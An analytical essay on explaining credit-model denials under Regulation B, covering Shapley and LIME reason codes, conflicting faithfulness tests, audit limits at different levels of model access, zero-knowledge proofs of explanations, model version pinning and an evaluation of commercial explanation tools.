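A reason can be true of the model and still be a poor guide to risk. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) distinguishes a factor's contribution to a score from the evidence it adds about default. Once a lender knows about an applicant's late payments and recent inquiries, high utilisation may add little information about whether she will repay, yet it may still lower her score heavily. Regulation B requires the lender to state the factors that the system scored, so the lender still has to name utilisation.

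An explanation should therefore represent the model accurately, but researchers measure that accuracy in conflicting ways. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* with a small invented model that has four inputs, A to D, and produces a score of 20. Resetting A alone to a baseline value lowers the score by 12, while resetting B, C or D alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. They then compare three explanations, each of which gives every input a number and so identifies a top two.

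| Top two inputs | Error in predicting single resets (lower is better) | Score lost when only these two stay (lower is better) | Score lost when these two are reset (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test. The one that predicts every reset correctly does worst on the other two. This happens even though adding an input never lowers the model's score.

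Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices behind every test. The comparison is the choice of which altered applicants to run through the model. The assessment is the choice of what response counts in the explanation's favour, such as a large drop in the score or no drop at all. The aggregation is the choice of how to combine the results, usually by averaging. Shanklin and colleagues rebuilt eight published tests from these parts and concluded that "accurate" is an incomplete instruction. For example, a notice that lists history and utilisation could mean that the refusal depended on those two factors, or that those two would have been enough for a refusal. A test of one claim doesn't check the other.

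A vendor's assurance that its codes passed a fidelity test is therefore of little use to a bank until the vendor specifies the test. The bank can use the framework to identify what to ask about, but not to choose the test.

### Choosing the reference applicant

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to the Nair procedure, for which Wells Fargo later filed a patent application, and ask how far the purpose of a notice determines the choices made in that procedure. They think it determines fairly well which reference applicant to use. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving her, so the natural comparison is with a person who only just qualified. One of the two comparisons in Regulation B's comments works this way. This comparison also suits the aim of educating applicants, because it shows where they fell short of the lender's requirements.

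The Nair procedure allows a near-pass reference, but the illustration above uses a reference applicant with a 1.6% risk, far below the 25% threshold. Nair and colleagues list other options, including the nearest point at which the model would have approved the applicant, though they warn that a reference that changes with each applicant may be hard to explain to customers. In the car loan case, the argument for a near-pass reference supports listing utilisation before history, though either order is lawful.

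Even among references near the approval line, the choice of reference can change the main reason for a denial. Sudjianto, who also worked on the Nair procedure, and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency and 53% utilisation. When they compared her with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, her largest problem was delinquency. They then compared her with people who had narrowly passed despite delinquency histories more like hers, and who used 27% of their credit on average. Her largest problem became revolving credit, although her file and the model were unchanged.

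The broad sample seems the better choice for a notice. Comparing a delinquent applicant mainly with other delinquent applicants hides much of the effect of her delinquency, even though it may be why she was denied. The narrower comparison could be more useful as advice, because it shows how people with records like hers qualified.

### When two factors count only together

The purpose of a notice helps much less when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to an applicant's log-odds only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

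The Shapley value for history and utilisation averages what each adds over the two orders in which they can change. Whichever changes first adds nothing and the second adds 4, so each averages 2. This puts both below delinquency and inquiries, which are the factors a notice with room for two reasons would name. Yet correcting either history or utilisation alone would remove the whole 4, more than any other single correction. If the bureau had misreported her utilisation, nothing in the notice would prompt her to check it.

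The paper's counter-case shows that the obvious remedy, ranking each factor by how much the log-odds would fall if the lender corrected it alone, can also fail. Suppose a single penalty applies when either or both factors are adverse. If an applicant has both problems, correcting one leaves the full penalty in place, so this method assigns zero to both factors, although together they add 4 to her log-odds. The Shapley contributions are the same as before, because whichever factor changes first now gets the 4 and the other gets nothing.

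| Factor | Shapley contribution under either rule | Fall from correcting it alone, if the penalty needs both factors | Fall from correcting it alone, if one factor is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Each of the two factors is necessary for the penalty under one rule and sufficient for it under the other. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) makes a similar distinction, sorting explanations based on alternative outcomes into necessary and sufficient reasons. An applicant can't tell from a bare list of factors on a notice which kind of reason she is reading.

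Ranking by single corrections also gives a poor pair of reasons in the case where it looks strongest, when the penalty applies only if both factors are present. A two-reason notice would then list history and utilisation, and an applicant who fixed both would gain 4. Fixing delinquency and inquiries, the top two reasons in the Shapley ranking, would gain 5.5. Fixing delinquency and either history or utilisation would gain 7, the most of any pair, but neither ranking has such a pair as its top two.

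Regulation B doesn't resolve this, because it has no rule for sharing a joint effect. In this example the lender can avoid the problem by listing every factor involved, since four reasons will fit on the notice. With hundreds of inputs that may not be possible, and under Shapley values the factors behind a joint penalty rank lower the more of them it requires. A penalty of 6 that requires three factors adds only 2 to each.

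A lender could instead treat the interacting factors as one and write in a reason such as "short credit history combined with high utilisation", which would rank first here with 4. The researchers in the Nair study did something close to this by accident when they merged overlapping inputs. They noticed interaction in two pairs of inputs, one measuring utilisation and the other debt, so merging each pair also kept its joint effect undivided. History and utilisation don't overlap, so a lender would have to look for their interaction in the model before it could write the combined reason.

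### Reasons are a poor substitute for advice

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, doubt that a short list of factors is as useful to applicants as it looks. They discuss principal reasons together with counterfactual explanations, which state a change that would have led to a different decision, such as $5,000 more income. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) had proposed these for automated decisions, and its ideal version alters the person's details as little as possible. Both kinds of explanation name a few factors and leave out the rest. Barocas and colleagues argue that they help people only on four assumptions:

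- A change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do.
- The lender can put different factors on a common scale using only its training data.
- The factors matter only to this decision and not to the rest of the person's life.
- The model stays the same over time, responds to each factor in one direction, and gives only a yes or a no.

The assumptions behind stated reasons often fail. An applicant who is told that her income is too low might take a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment and could get her refused again. A model might score people with two to four years in a job higher than people with five or more, so an applicant given "length of employment" as a reason wouldn't know whether more or less time would help. In one lender's data, $5,000 of income might be equivalent to a year in a job, while in another's the figure is $10,000.

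The best reply relies on the paper's own distinction between counterfactuals, which guide an applicant's next attempt, and principal reasons, which justify a decision the lender has already made. A principal reason therefore belongs on the notice even if the applicant can't change it. The notice doesn't have to explain how a factor affected the decision or what to do about it, so the assumptions about actions and the rest of a person's life are mostly a problem for counterfactuals, and for principal reasons only when someone presents them as advice.

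The objection about scale is also weaker for notices than it appears. The comparisons in Regulation B's comments use the applicant's score on each factor, and the Nair procedure uses log-odds. In both cases the model has already put dollars and years on a common scale, so neither method has to weigh one against the other.

Lenders can reduce the problem of direction when they build the model. Nair and colleagues argue that credit models should respond in only one direction to factors such as delinquency. When they imposed this constraint on six of the ten inputs in a simulation, the constrained network ranked new customers by risk slightly better than the unconstrained one (0.797 against 0.787, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This was one simulated dataset, so the constraint could make rankings worse on other data, but lenders need not assume that the loss would be large.

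The critique is still a fair objection to the hope that notices would teach people how to qualify. A reason can be true without doing that, so a lender that wants to give advice should give it separately.

### An attribution may not predict the effect of a change

A lender can go badly wrong by basing such advice on the contributions themselves, because the factor with the largest share may not be the one most worth changing. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers any feature attribution that is complete, meaning the shares add up to the gap from the baseline, and linear, meaning that where inputs don't interact, each input's share depends on that input alone. SHAP, the common software for estimating Shapley values, and the Nair procedure both have these properties.

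Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. She has one worst-case success rate for models where the output rises and another for models where it falls. If the class of possible models is rich enough, the two rates can't add up to more than 1, which she could achieve by tossing a coin.

The proof uses the fact that an attribution depends on the model's behaviour as far out as the baseline, while the question concerns only its behaviour near the applicant. One can change the model far from the applicant to give her attribution any value, without changing the model's behaviour near her. The history and utilisation example shows a similar gap on a small scale. Both penalty rules produce the same four Shapley contributions, but correcting the history removes 4 under one rule and nothing under the other.

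Rich model classes contain many strange models that no lender would train, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained small neural networks on five standard tabular datasets, one on credit approval, and several image datasets. They moved each numerical input by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the model's output changed. SHAP performed about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not reliably.

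The theorem concerns a different claim from the one made in an adverse action notice. The statement "Delinquency accounts for most of the gap between you and a typical approved applicant" can be true even if a small change in delinquency would have no effect. The theorem shows that a lender would be wrong to present Shapley shares as a forecast of what such a change would do, but Regulation B doesn't require that forecast.

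The theorem also has exceptions. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and a lender that constrains its model to respond to delinquency in one direction already knows that direction. The lender still can't tell from the constraint how large the effect is, because both penalty rules in the example satisfy it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend measuring the size of an effect by running the model directly. A lender that wants to know what correcting the history would do can change that entry and run the application again. Broader questions take more runs. For a model whose output can't change too steeply, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs matters, with a detection rate above 90% and no false alarms. This takes little computing, but the lender must be able to run the model, and a bank with only a score and reason codes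 cannot.

### When the party explaining has something to gain

These choices would matter less if a neutral party made them. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out that a refused applicant may want grounds to contest the decision, and the lender would rather not supply them. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, only various reasonable summaries, and that the lender can pick the one that suits it. The lender can choose the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data, and even the model, since two equally accurate models may yield different reasons.

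A lender could choose which explanation to give without lying. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 inputs, researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. In an invented example with two groups of people, they changed the reference data from one group to everyone, and almost all the responsibility moved from one input to the other. An outsider would struggle to show that the lender had chosen the wrong counterfactual or the wrong reference data.

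*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) formalizes part of this argument. Its central theorem, verified by the proof checker Lean, shows that when inputs overlap closely, no ranking of them can be complete, faithful to the model and stable across equally good models. This is less of a problem for a notice, because the lender has to explain the model that refused the applicant, even if another model would have ranked two measures of late payment the other way round. Merging the two measures into one reason also removes much of the difficulty.

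Several explanations of a denial can be acceptable while many others are false. If an input had no effect on an applicant's score under any combination of the other inputs, naming it as a reason is false. In the Nair study, delinquency made up three-quarters of the gap for the higher-risk applicant, so leaving it out would be very hard to defend. There is most room for choice among factors of similar weight, but a notice with four reasons can often include them all.

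A lender can also give up most of its freedom to choose an explanation by fixing the method, the reference applicants and the groups of inputs before it sees an application, and then applying them to everyone. It then can't select a convenient reason for one person. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner with the source code and training data could rule out manipulation, but say the examiner still couldn't identify one correct explanation. They also expect much of their criticism not to apply to simple, interpretable models, but knew of no research that had tested this.

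They go further and call explanations redundant once an examiner can query the model, because the examiner could look for discrimination directly. That is a fair point about regulators, but it leaves out the applicant. An examiner who tests a model for bias won't discover that a bureau recorded one woman's card balance wrongly, but she might if her denial notice names credit utilisation.

When a lender buys a model, the vendor often sets the method for generating reasons and uses it for many lenders. This makes it harder for a lender to tailor a reason to one applicant, but the vendor may choose a method that suits itself. For example, a single reference group for all lenders is cheaper to maintain than one for each.

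## Theory: what can be checked at each level of model access

Even a vendor that chooses its explanation method in advance can apply it wrongly or misreport the result. A bank's chance of noticing depends on how much access it has to the model. The table lists six levels of access, and each level includes those above it.

| What the lender has | What it can verify | What it still takes on trust |
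|---|---|---|
| The score only | That the score missed the pass mark, and any reason that comes from the lender's own rules | Every reason that comes from the score |
| The score and the vendor's reason codes | That the codes fit the applicant's file and the printed phrases fit the codes | That those factors lowered her score the most |
| A limited number of queries | That changing a listed factor changes her score, and by how much | That no unlisted factor mattered more |
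| Unlimited queries on a fixed version of the model | How the factors rank against a reference applicant of the lender's choice | That each input measures what its name suggests |
| The model file, the explanation code and the reference data | That the vendor's own method produces the codes it sent | How the vendor defined the inputs and trained the model |
| Training data and documentation as well | What each input measures and how the vendor built the model | That the credit bureau's records are right |

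Vendors do not always grant access in this order. A vendor that closely guards its model could still define every input for the bank, which would help at any level of access.

### From a bare score to the training data

If the bank in the car loan case sees only the score of 85, it can confirm that the woman missed the pass mark of 120. It can also confirm any reason that comes from its own rules, such as a minimum income, because it applied those rules itself. It can't give a reason for the score. Regulation B requires the factors that the system actually scored, so it isn't enough for a loan officer to see three late payments in the woman's file and guess that they lowered her score.

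The bank can compare reason codes with the credit report. If a code stands for recent delinquency and the report has no late payments, either the code is wrong or the vendor scored a different file. The bank can also look for odd patterns across its refusals, such as the same two codes on nearly all of them. These checks mostly catch clerical mistakes, and a code that names a real but minor weakness will pass them. In the car loan case, "too many recent inquiries" would look reasonable for anyone with a few inquiries on their report, even though the woman's number of inquiries matched that of the people who barely passed.

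Query access lets the bank experiment if it can edit the inputs. If the vendor fetches the credit file itself and the bank can submit only a name and address, the bank gets scores for real people but can't test how changing an input affects the score. If the inputs are editable, the bank can replace the woman's utilisation with a figure typical of people who barely passed and rescore her with one query. Her score rises from 85 to 110, which confirms that utilisation counted against her.

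A few more queries would test the other factors on the notice. Showing that the notice left out nothing important takes many more. For a model with 200 inputs, changing each input separately takes 200 queries, and changing every pair takes another 19,900. Pairs matter because either of two factors can trigger the same penalty, as a short history or high utilisation could in the earlier example. Only a query that corrects both factors reveals such a penalty.

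With unlimited queries, the bank can run the Shapley procedure from Nair and colleagues itself, as long as the vendor returns a score and not just a decision. With twenty factors, that takes 1,048,576 runs. The bank can also choose people who barely met its own pass mark as the reference group. If the vendor updates the model partway through, the results will mix two models.

The bank's ranking might still differ from the vendor's reason codes without either being wrong, since the two may have used different reference applicants or grouped the inputs differently. To check whether the vendor made a mistake, the bank needs the vendor's explanation code and reference data so it can repeat the calculation. Having the model file also saves a lot of searching. In a model made of decision trees, the bank can see at once which inputs appear in no branch and so affected nobody's score.

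Much of the training data and documentation is unnecessary for a notice, because the lender does not have to explain why a factor predicts default. The lender still needs the definitions of the model's inputs to describe the factors correctly. An input labelled "inquiries, 6 months" might count every inquiry or treat several car loan inquiries within two weeks as one. Querying the model would show how the score responds to that number but not how the vendor calculated it.

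### A surrogate that agrees 95% of the time

A bank without query access can try to imitate the vendor's model by training a surrogate model on its past applications and the vendor's decisions on them. It then takes the reasons for a denial from the surrogate. The usual evidence for this method is a high rate of agreement between the two models, which can be very misleading when most applicants are approved.

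Suppose the vendor's model refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, and the surrogate reaches the same decision on 95% of the 10,000. All 500 disagreements could be among the 1,000 refused applicants.

| | Vendor's model refuses | Vendor's model approves |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate refuses | 500 | 0 |
| Surrogate approves | 500 | 9,000 |

The surrogate would then approve half the people the vendor's model refused (500), so it could not explain their refusals. Even a surrogate that approved everyone would agree with the vendor's model 90% of the time. To guarantee 95% agreement among the refused from the overall figure alone, the bank would need 99.5% overall agreement, or at most 50 disagreements.

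It is easier to measure separately how often the surrogate agrees with the vendor's model on refused applicants, and a bank should ask for that figure whenever a vendor uses a surrogate to explain its model. But two models can refuse the same people for different reasons. If applicants in certain occupations tend to have low incomes, a surrogate might rely on income where the vendor's model relies on occupation, and the denial notice would then name the wrong factor.

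### How many cases an outside audit needs

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor in much the same position as a bank that receives reason codes but can't query the model. The auditor sees a random sample of applicants, with the model's decision and explanation for each, but can't choose whom to test. The paper proves limits on how well this auditor can measure the quality of the explanations.

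An explanation here is a region around the applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to predict the model's decisions within it. For example, the rule might be that the model refuses people with files like hers if they use more than 80% of their credit. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gets the decision wrong. The average error could be the same whether a few people get terrible explanations or many get mediocre ones. A surrogate's overall agreement with the model is misleading for the same reason. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore set an error threshold, γ, and have the auditor estimate the share of applicants whose explanations have errors above it.

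To check a rule, the auditor needs other applicants who fall in the same region, and these are scarce if the region is small. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region. The auditor has a relative tolerance ε₁ on the threshold and an absolute tolerance ε₂ on the estimated share, and ε is the larger of the two. For any auditing method, there is some model and some set of explanations for which the estimate misses the tolerances at least a third of the time if the number of applicants, n, satisfies:

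n ≤ c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. The result assumes that both tolerances are below 1/48, that γ is below 1/3, that λ is smaller than ε₂², and that the data vary continuously in at least one input. It is a worst-case result, and is more useful for estimating how quickly the required number of applicants grows than for calculating that number for a particular bank. When the tolerances are small, halving the smallest region roughly doubles the number of applicants needed.

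A matching result shows that an audit can succeed with 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) applicants, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the smallest region holds one applicant in a thousand, and γ and both tolerances are 0.1, that is about ten million. A better method might need fewer, but a small bank is unlikely to have close to ten million applicants.

The region an explanation covers can also shrink very fast as a model gains inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed data on three nested spheres where, for some applicants, any straight-line rule must either be wrong at least a sixth of the time or cover no more than 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion. Real credit data don't look like nested spheres, and the researchers accept that some explanations can be audited on tables with few inputs, so models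 with hundreds of inputs are more concerning.

These results don't cover Shapley values, which specify neither a region nor a rule. That doesn't help a bank, because a reason code for utilisation doesn't predict anything about other applicants, so collecting more of them doesn't directly test it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that explanations for complex models need an auditor with more access. Even query access would remove one obstacle, since a bank that can edit applications can create ones like the woman's instead of waiting for similar people to apply.

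A refused applicant can check even less, because she sees only her own case. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that a remote user cannot tell from one decision and one explanation whether a model relied on inputs its owner wanted to hide. Half of all possible yes-or-no models that use only permitted inputs would also refuse her. An explanation based on any of these models would match her file and her refusal, even if it did not describe the model that refused her.

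Comparing several decisions can reveal more. If two applicants match on every permitted input and the model refuses only one, some other input must have made the difference. Trying every combination of inputs would find any such pair, but this is impractical for most models. Le Merrer and Trédan tested a neural network on a German credit dataset with 24 inputs and treated four of them, including age and sex, as inputs the lender would want to hide. They calculated that a user would need between 160 and 2,555 pairs of applications to be 99% confident that the network was not using a particular hidden input. Inputs that rarely changed the decision required the most pairs.

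A bank could manage a few thousand queries if its vendor allowed them. The difficulty is that Le Merrer and Trédan treat an explanation as a general rule, which a single counterexample refutes, whereas Regulation B doesn't require the reasons in a notice to be general rules. A notice that lists utilisation doesn't imply that the lender refuses everyone with the same utilisation, so an approved applicant with the same utilisation wouldn't prove the notice wrong.

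Explanations can also reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. *XAudit* (2022) found a substantial reduction on average, though the worst cases still took many queries. It left open what happens when the explanations are inaccurate, which is what a bank most needs to investigate. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that a model's owner can mislead common explanation tools, including SHAP.

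### Whether queries are enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. A finite number of queries can prove that a fault exists, but can't rule one out unless the auditor makes further assumptions about the model. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try, and a developer that knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Queries also don't show how the parts of a system fit together. A bank might be unable to tell whether the model lowered an applicant's score or the vendor applied a separate rule afterwards, and these would call for different reasons for the denial.

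Casper and colleagues therefore recommend access to the model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to code, documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. The second probably matters more for credit. Several techniques in the paper, such as retraining a model to bring out hidden abilities, are mainly useful for large generative models, and a bank would learn little about a scorecard from them. A list of input definitions and vendor rules, however, could change what the bank prints on its notices.

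*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends more limited access. It treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Queries work on any type of model and carry less risk for the owner than deeper access. They also test how the system behaves, whereas a document may describe a model that the vendor has since changed. Queries lose that advantage if the vendor's test connection runs a different version from the one that scores applicants.

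Both papers accept that an auditor needs at least query access, and whether a bank needs more depends on what it wants to verify. The ranking of factors in a Shapley calculation depends only on the model's outputs, so enough queries will establish it. Queries are weaker at showing that an unlisted factor had no effect, but they become much more useful under the reasonable assumption that the model responds to each input in only one direction. The bank can then set 50 unlisted inputs to their best possible values in a single query. If the score doesn't change, no smaller improvement in those inputs would have changed it either, with the rest of the applicant's file held fixed. This test would still miss a penalty that those inputs share with a listed factor. The bank would also need the model file or a trustworthy document to know that the assumption holds.

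### Letting someone else examine the model

A vendor that won't show its model to every customer may agree to show it to one independent validator. Bank regulators' 2026 guidance accepts validation by an outside party. The validator could repeat the vendor's calculation on a sample of refused applicants and report how often the reason codes matched. The bank would then rely on the validator instead of the vendor, which is an improvement only if the validator is competent and doesn't depend on the vendor's goodwill.

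Casper and colleagues describe several ways to limit leaks during such a review. The vendor can host the validator on its own premises, much as nuclear facilities admit international inspectors. It can let the validator test the model through a connection that prevents copying. It can also give the validator a mock model and mock data for developing tests, then run the finished tests on the real ones. Financial auditing provides the legal precedents, including confidentiality terms, common professional standards and rules against conflicts of interest.

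Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their access and methods, because the results are hard to interpret otherwise. A bank that receives a report saying the vendor's model "passed validation" should ask which version the validator examined and whether anyone tested the reason codes or only the predictions.

Secure hardware can show which version of a model ran. Some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot tamper with in normal use, and that issues a signed record of which program ran there. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes audits that use this hardware to let outsiders confirm which model the auditor tested and under what conditions, and that nobody altered the results. A vendor could run its scoring model and explanation software on such hardware. The calculations would run at close to normal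 speed, but the bank would have to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have broken such protections before.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a validator or a chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing proofs for AI by what they certify: a single output, the training of a model, or some property of the training, such as a privacy protection. None of these categories directly covers an explanation given to an individual.

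*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking a vendor's explanations without seeing the model's internal numbers. Before scoring anyone, the vendor fixes the settings of its explanation method and publishes a commitment, a short string that ties the vendor to those numbers but reveals nothing about them. For each applicant, the vendor then sends the decision, the explanation and a proof, which the recipient checks against the commitment. A valid proof shows that the committed model and the agreed method produced the explanation, so the vendor can't score people with one model and explain another.

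The method is a version of LIME, a common technique for explaining a model's output for one applicant. The software creates artificial applicants close to the real one, runs the model on them, fits a simple linear model to the results and reports the inputs with the largest weights. Both sides contribute to the random numbers behind the artificial applicants, so the vendor can't pick a convenient set. To save time, the proof doesn't repeat the fitting and only establishes that the vendor's linear model is very close to the best fit.

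Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard datasets, two of them about credit, using small neural networks and forests of five or six decision trees. With ordinary LIME and a neural network, a 64-processor server took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce each proof, and checking one took about 0.12 seconds. They also tried a variant that first looks for a nearby point where the decision changes and explains the model there. This may suit refusals better because it focuses on the boundary between refusal and approval, but each proof took nearly five minutes.

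These times would be too long for instant decisions but not for notices, because a lender has thirty days to send a notice and needs proofs only for people it refuses. At 1.5 minutes each, 1,000 refusals would take one server about 25 hours. The bigger uncertainty is how much longer each proof would take for a commercial model with hundreds of inputs and hundreds of trees.

A valid proof shows that the vendor ran LIME correctly, but not that LIME's explanation is faithful to the model. The proof also doesn't check the applicant's data, so it won't detect a credit bureau's error. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a vendor could also train a model so that its explanations look harmless, and they suggest a separate proof of training to address this.

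*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) provides such a proof for XGBoost, popular software that builds a model from many small decision trees. The vendor commits to a model and a dataset, then proves that the standard training procedure turns that dataset into that model. This rules out a model that the vendor altered by hand, but the vendor could still have chosen misleading data. The proof also requires a live exchange between the vendor and whoever checks it, so a bank that checked it couldn't pass it on to a regulator as evidence. The paper leaves to future work a version that anyone could check.

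Other systems prove facts about groups of people. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) used real mortgage applications from 2022 to prove two statistics about a model without revealing it: the gap between groups in predicted outcomes, and calibration, or how closely predicted probabilities match actual results. They designed the system around the regulators' 2011 guidance on models, which the regulators had already replaced. A proof that two groups fare similarly on average can't establish why the model refused a particular applicant. The software also could not yet handle boosted trees, the type of model that XGBoost builds.

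| System | What the proof establishes | Test | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues, ordinary LIME | The explanation follows from the committed model and settings | Small neural networks with 14 to 23 inputs | Up to 1.5 minutes per applicant, 0.12 seconds to check |
| Yadav and colleagues, boundary variant | The same, for a point where the decision changes | The same networks | 4.85 minutes per applicant, 0.3 seconds to check |
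| Melissaris and colleagues | Standard training on the committed data produced the model | 100 trees, about 30,000 credit card customers | 22 to 38 minutes per model, 61 GB of data exchanged |
| Uddin and colleagues | A group statistic is correct for the sampled applications | 32,768 mortgage applications in 32 batches | Under 4 seconds per batch for the group gap, about 15 for calibration |

No system in the table proves the Shapley-based reasons that a vendor is likely to send. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves Shapley values, but it uses them to price training data, so each value belongs to a record in the dataset and not to a factor in someone's application. Adapting the idea to reason codes looks possible in principle, since the calculation is a weighted average of results from many runs of the model. However, each run would need its own proof, and ten factors require 1,024 runs.

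Proofs are much less practical for language models. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) cites a report that one leading system takes thousands of times longer to prove a language model's output than to produce it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it reviewed offered such proofs as a product. Even a fast proof would be of little use here, because it would establish that a particular model wrote the sentence "we refused you because of your payment history", and the sentence could still be false.

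### Replaying a past refusal

Each of these checks applies to a particular version of the model. Suppose the bank refuses the woman in March, the vendor updates its model in May, and she disputes the reasons in June. The bank sends her application through the vendor's connection again and gets a score of 97 with different codes. The bank can't tell from this result whether the March codes were right, because a different model produced the June codes and her credit report may also have changed.

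Researchers usually study how model updates affect future applications. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) examines whether advice that would have reversed a decision stays valid after the model changes, which matters to applicants who want to reapply. A statement of reasons explains a decision the lender has already made, so a later update can't change whether the statement is true, but it can make the statement impossible to verify.

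To prevent this, the vendor has to keep each version of the model unchanged and available, a practice known as version pinning, and someone has to record which version scored each applicant. Darapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call for an auditable chain from source data to decision, with a minimum set of details at every stage. For a refusal based on a bought score, the log would need to contain:

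- the credit report and application as they stood that day, and the input values that the model calculated from them;
- identifiers for the versions of the model and the explanation software;
- the score, the reason codes and the pass mark then in force;
- the reference data and the table that assigned inputs to codes;
- the starting value for any random numbers that the explanation method used.

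The last item matters because LIME and many implementations of SHAP rely on random samples, and a second run with new samples could reverse the order of two factors of nearly equal weight. Melissaris and colleagues note that ordinary XGBoost can also give slightly different results on different hardware, so they rebuilt it with more predictable arithmetic. A replay that gives 84.9 instead of 85 matters only if the difference moves the score across the pass mark or changes the fourth-ranked reason.

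A version number is only as reliable as the vendor that assigns it. The vendor could provide stronger evidence by giving the bank a digital fingerprint of the model file with each new version. Anyone who later receives the file can use the fingerprint to confirm that it is the same one. The fingerprint is easy to compute and reveals nothing useful about the model. It doesn't prove that this file produced the woman's score in March, but a validator could run her logged inputs through the file and check whether it returns 85. If it does, and the codes match, the bank has good evidence that it gave her the reasons the vendor's method produced.

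The bank can store an applicant's inputs, score and reason codes itself, but it doesn't have the model. Its contract therefore has to require the vendor, or an independent party holding a copy, to keep every version of the model for as long as an applicant could dispute a denial.

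## Experiments on explanation methods for credit-scoring models

A bank that can rerun a past denial can confirm which reasons the vendor's method gave, but not whether those were the factors that hurt the applicant most. Researchers have tested whether explanation methods find the right factors by running them on credit models and checking the results. They nearly always had access to the model, which a bank that buys scores does not have.

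### Commercial tools on four credit models

In April 2022, FinRegLab (2022) and two researchers at Stanford's business school released results from a test of commercial explanation tools. Blattner and Spiess (2023) published an updated version, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, the following year. They knew of no other independent public evaluation of such tools for consumer lending. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Their products have probably changed since, so the results are better evidence about methods than about what these companies sell today.

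The data came from one of the three national credit bureaus and covered people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. Default meant a serious delinquency or charge-off on any card, or a bankruptcy, within two years of opening the new card. About 15% of the people with a known outcome defaulted. The researchers prepared 652 inputs for each applicant, leaving out credit scores, location and estimates of income. They trained four models on about 313,000 applications.

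The table gives each model's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, much like a points scorecard.

| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

Blattner and Spiess call the first two models simple and the last two complex. They treated anyone with a predicted default risk above 10% as refused, and sampled 3,000 of these people. Five companies named four inputs behind each refusal, and the researchers added four open-source versions, making nine sets of answers.

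Six of the nine sets came from SHAP and three from LIME. Four of the SHAP sets listed the inputs that had raised the applicant's predicted risk the most. The other two SHAP sets ranked inputs by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, so an input that had helped an applicant could appear as a reason for refusing her. This would have happened to Nair and colleagues' higher-risk applicant, whose balance had the third-largest effect but lowered her predicted risk.

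### Two tests without an answer key

Nobody knew the correct four inputs for any refusal, so the researchers tested two things that they would expect of good answers.

In the first test, the researchers matched each refused applicant with the other person in the data who was most similar on the four named inputs, and checked whether the model approved that person. If it did, something other than those four inputs must have mattered. In the second test, they improved the four named inputs and measured how far the predicted risk fell. For comparison, they ran both tests on four inputs chosen at random.

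| Source of the four inputs | Neighbours approved, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Change in predicted risk, complex models | Change in predicted risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, harmful inputs only | 4% | 9% | −4 points | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | +1 point | −12 points |
| Random choice | 33% | 27% | 0 | +1 point |

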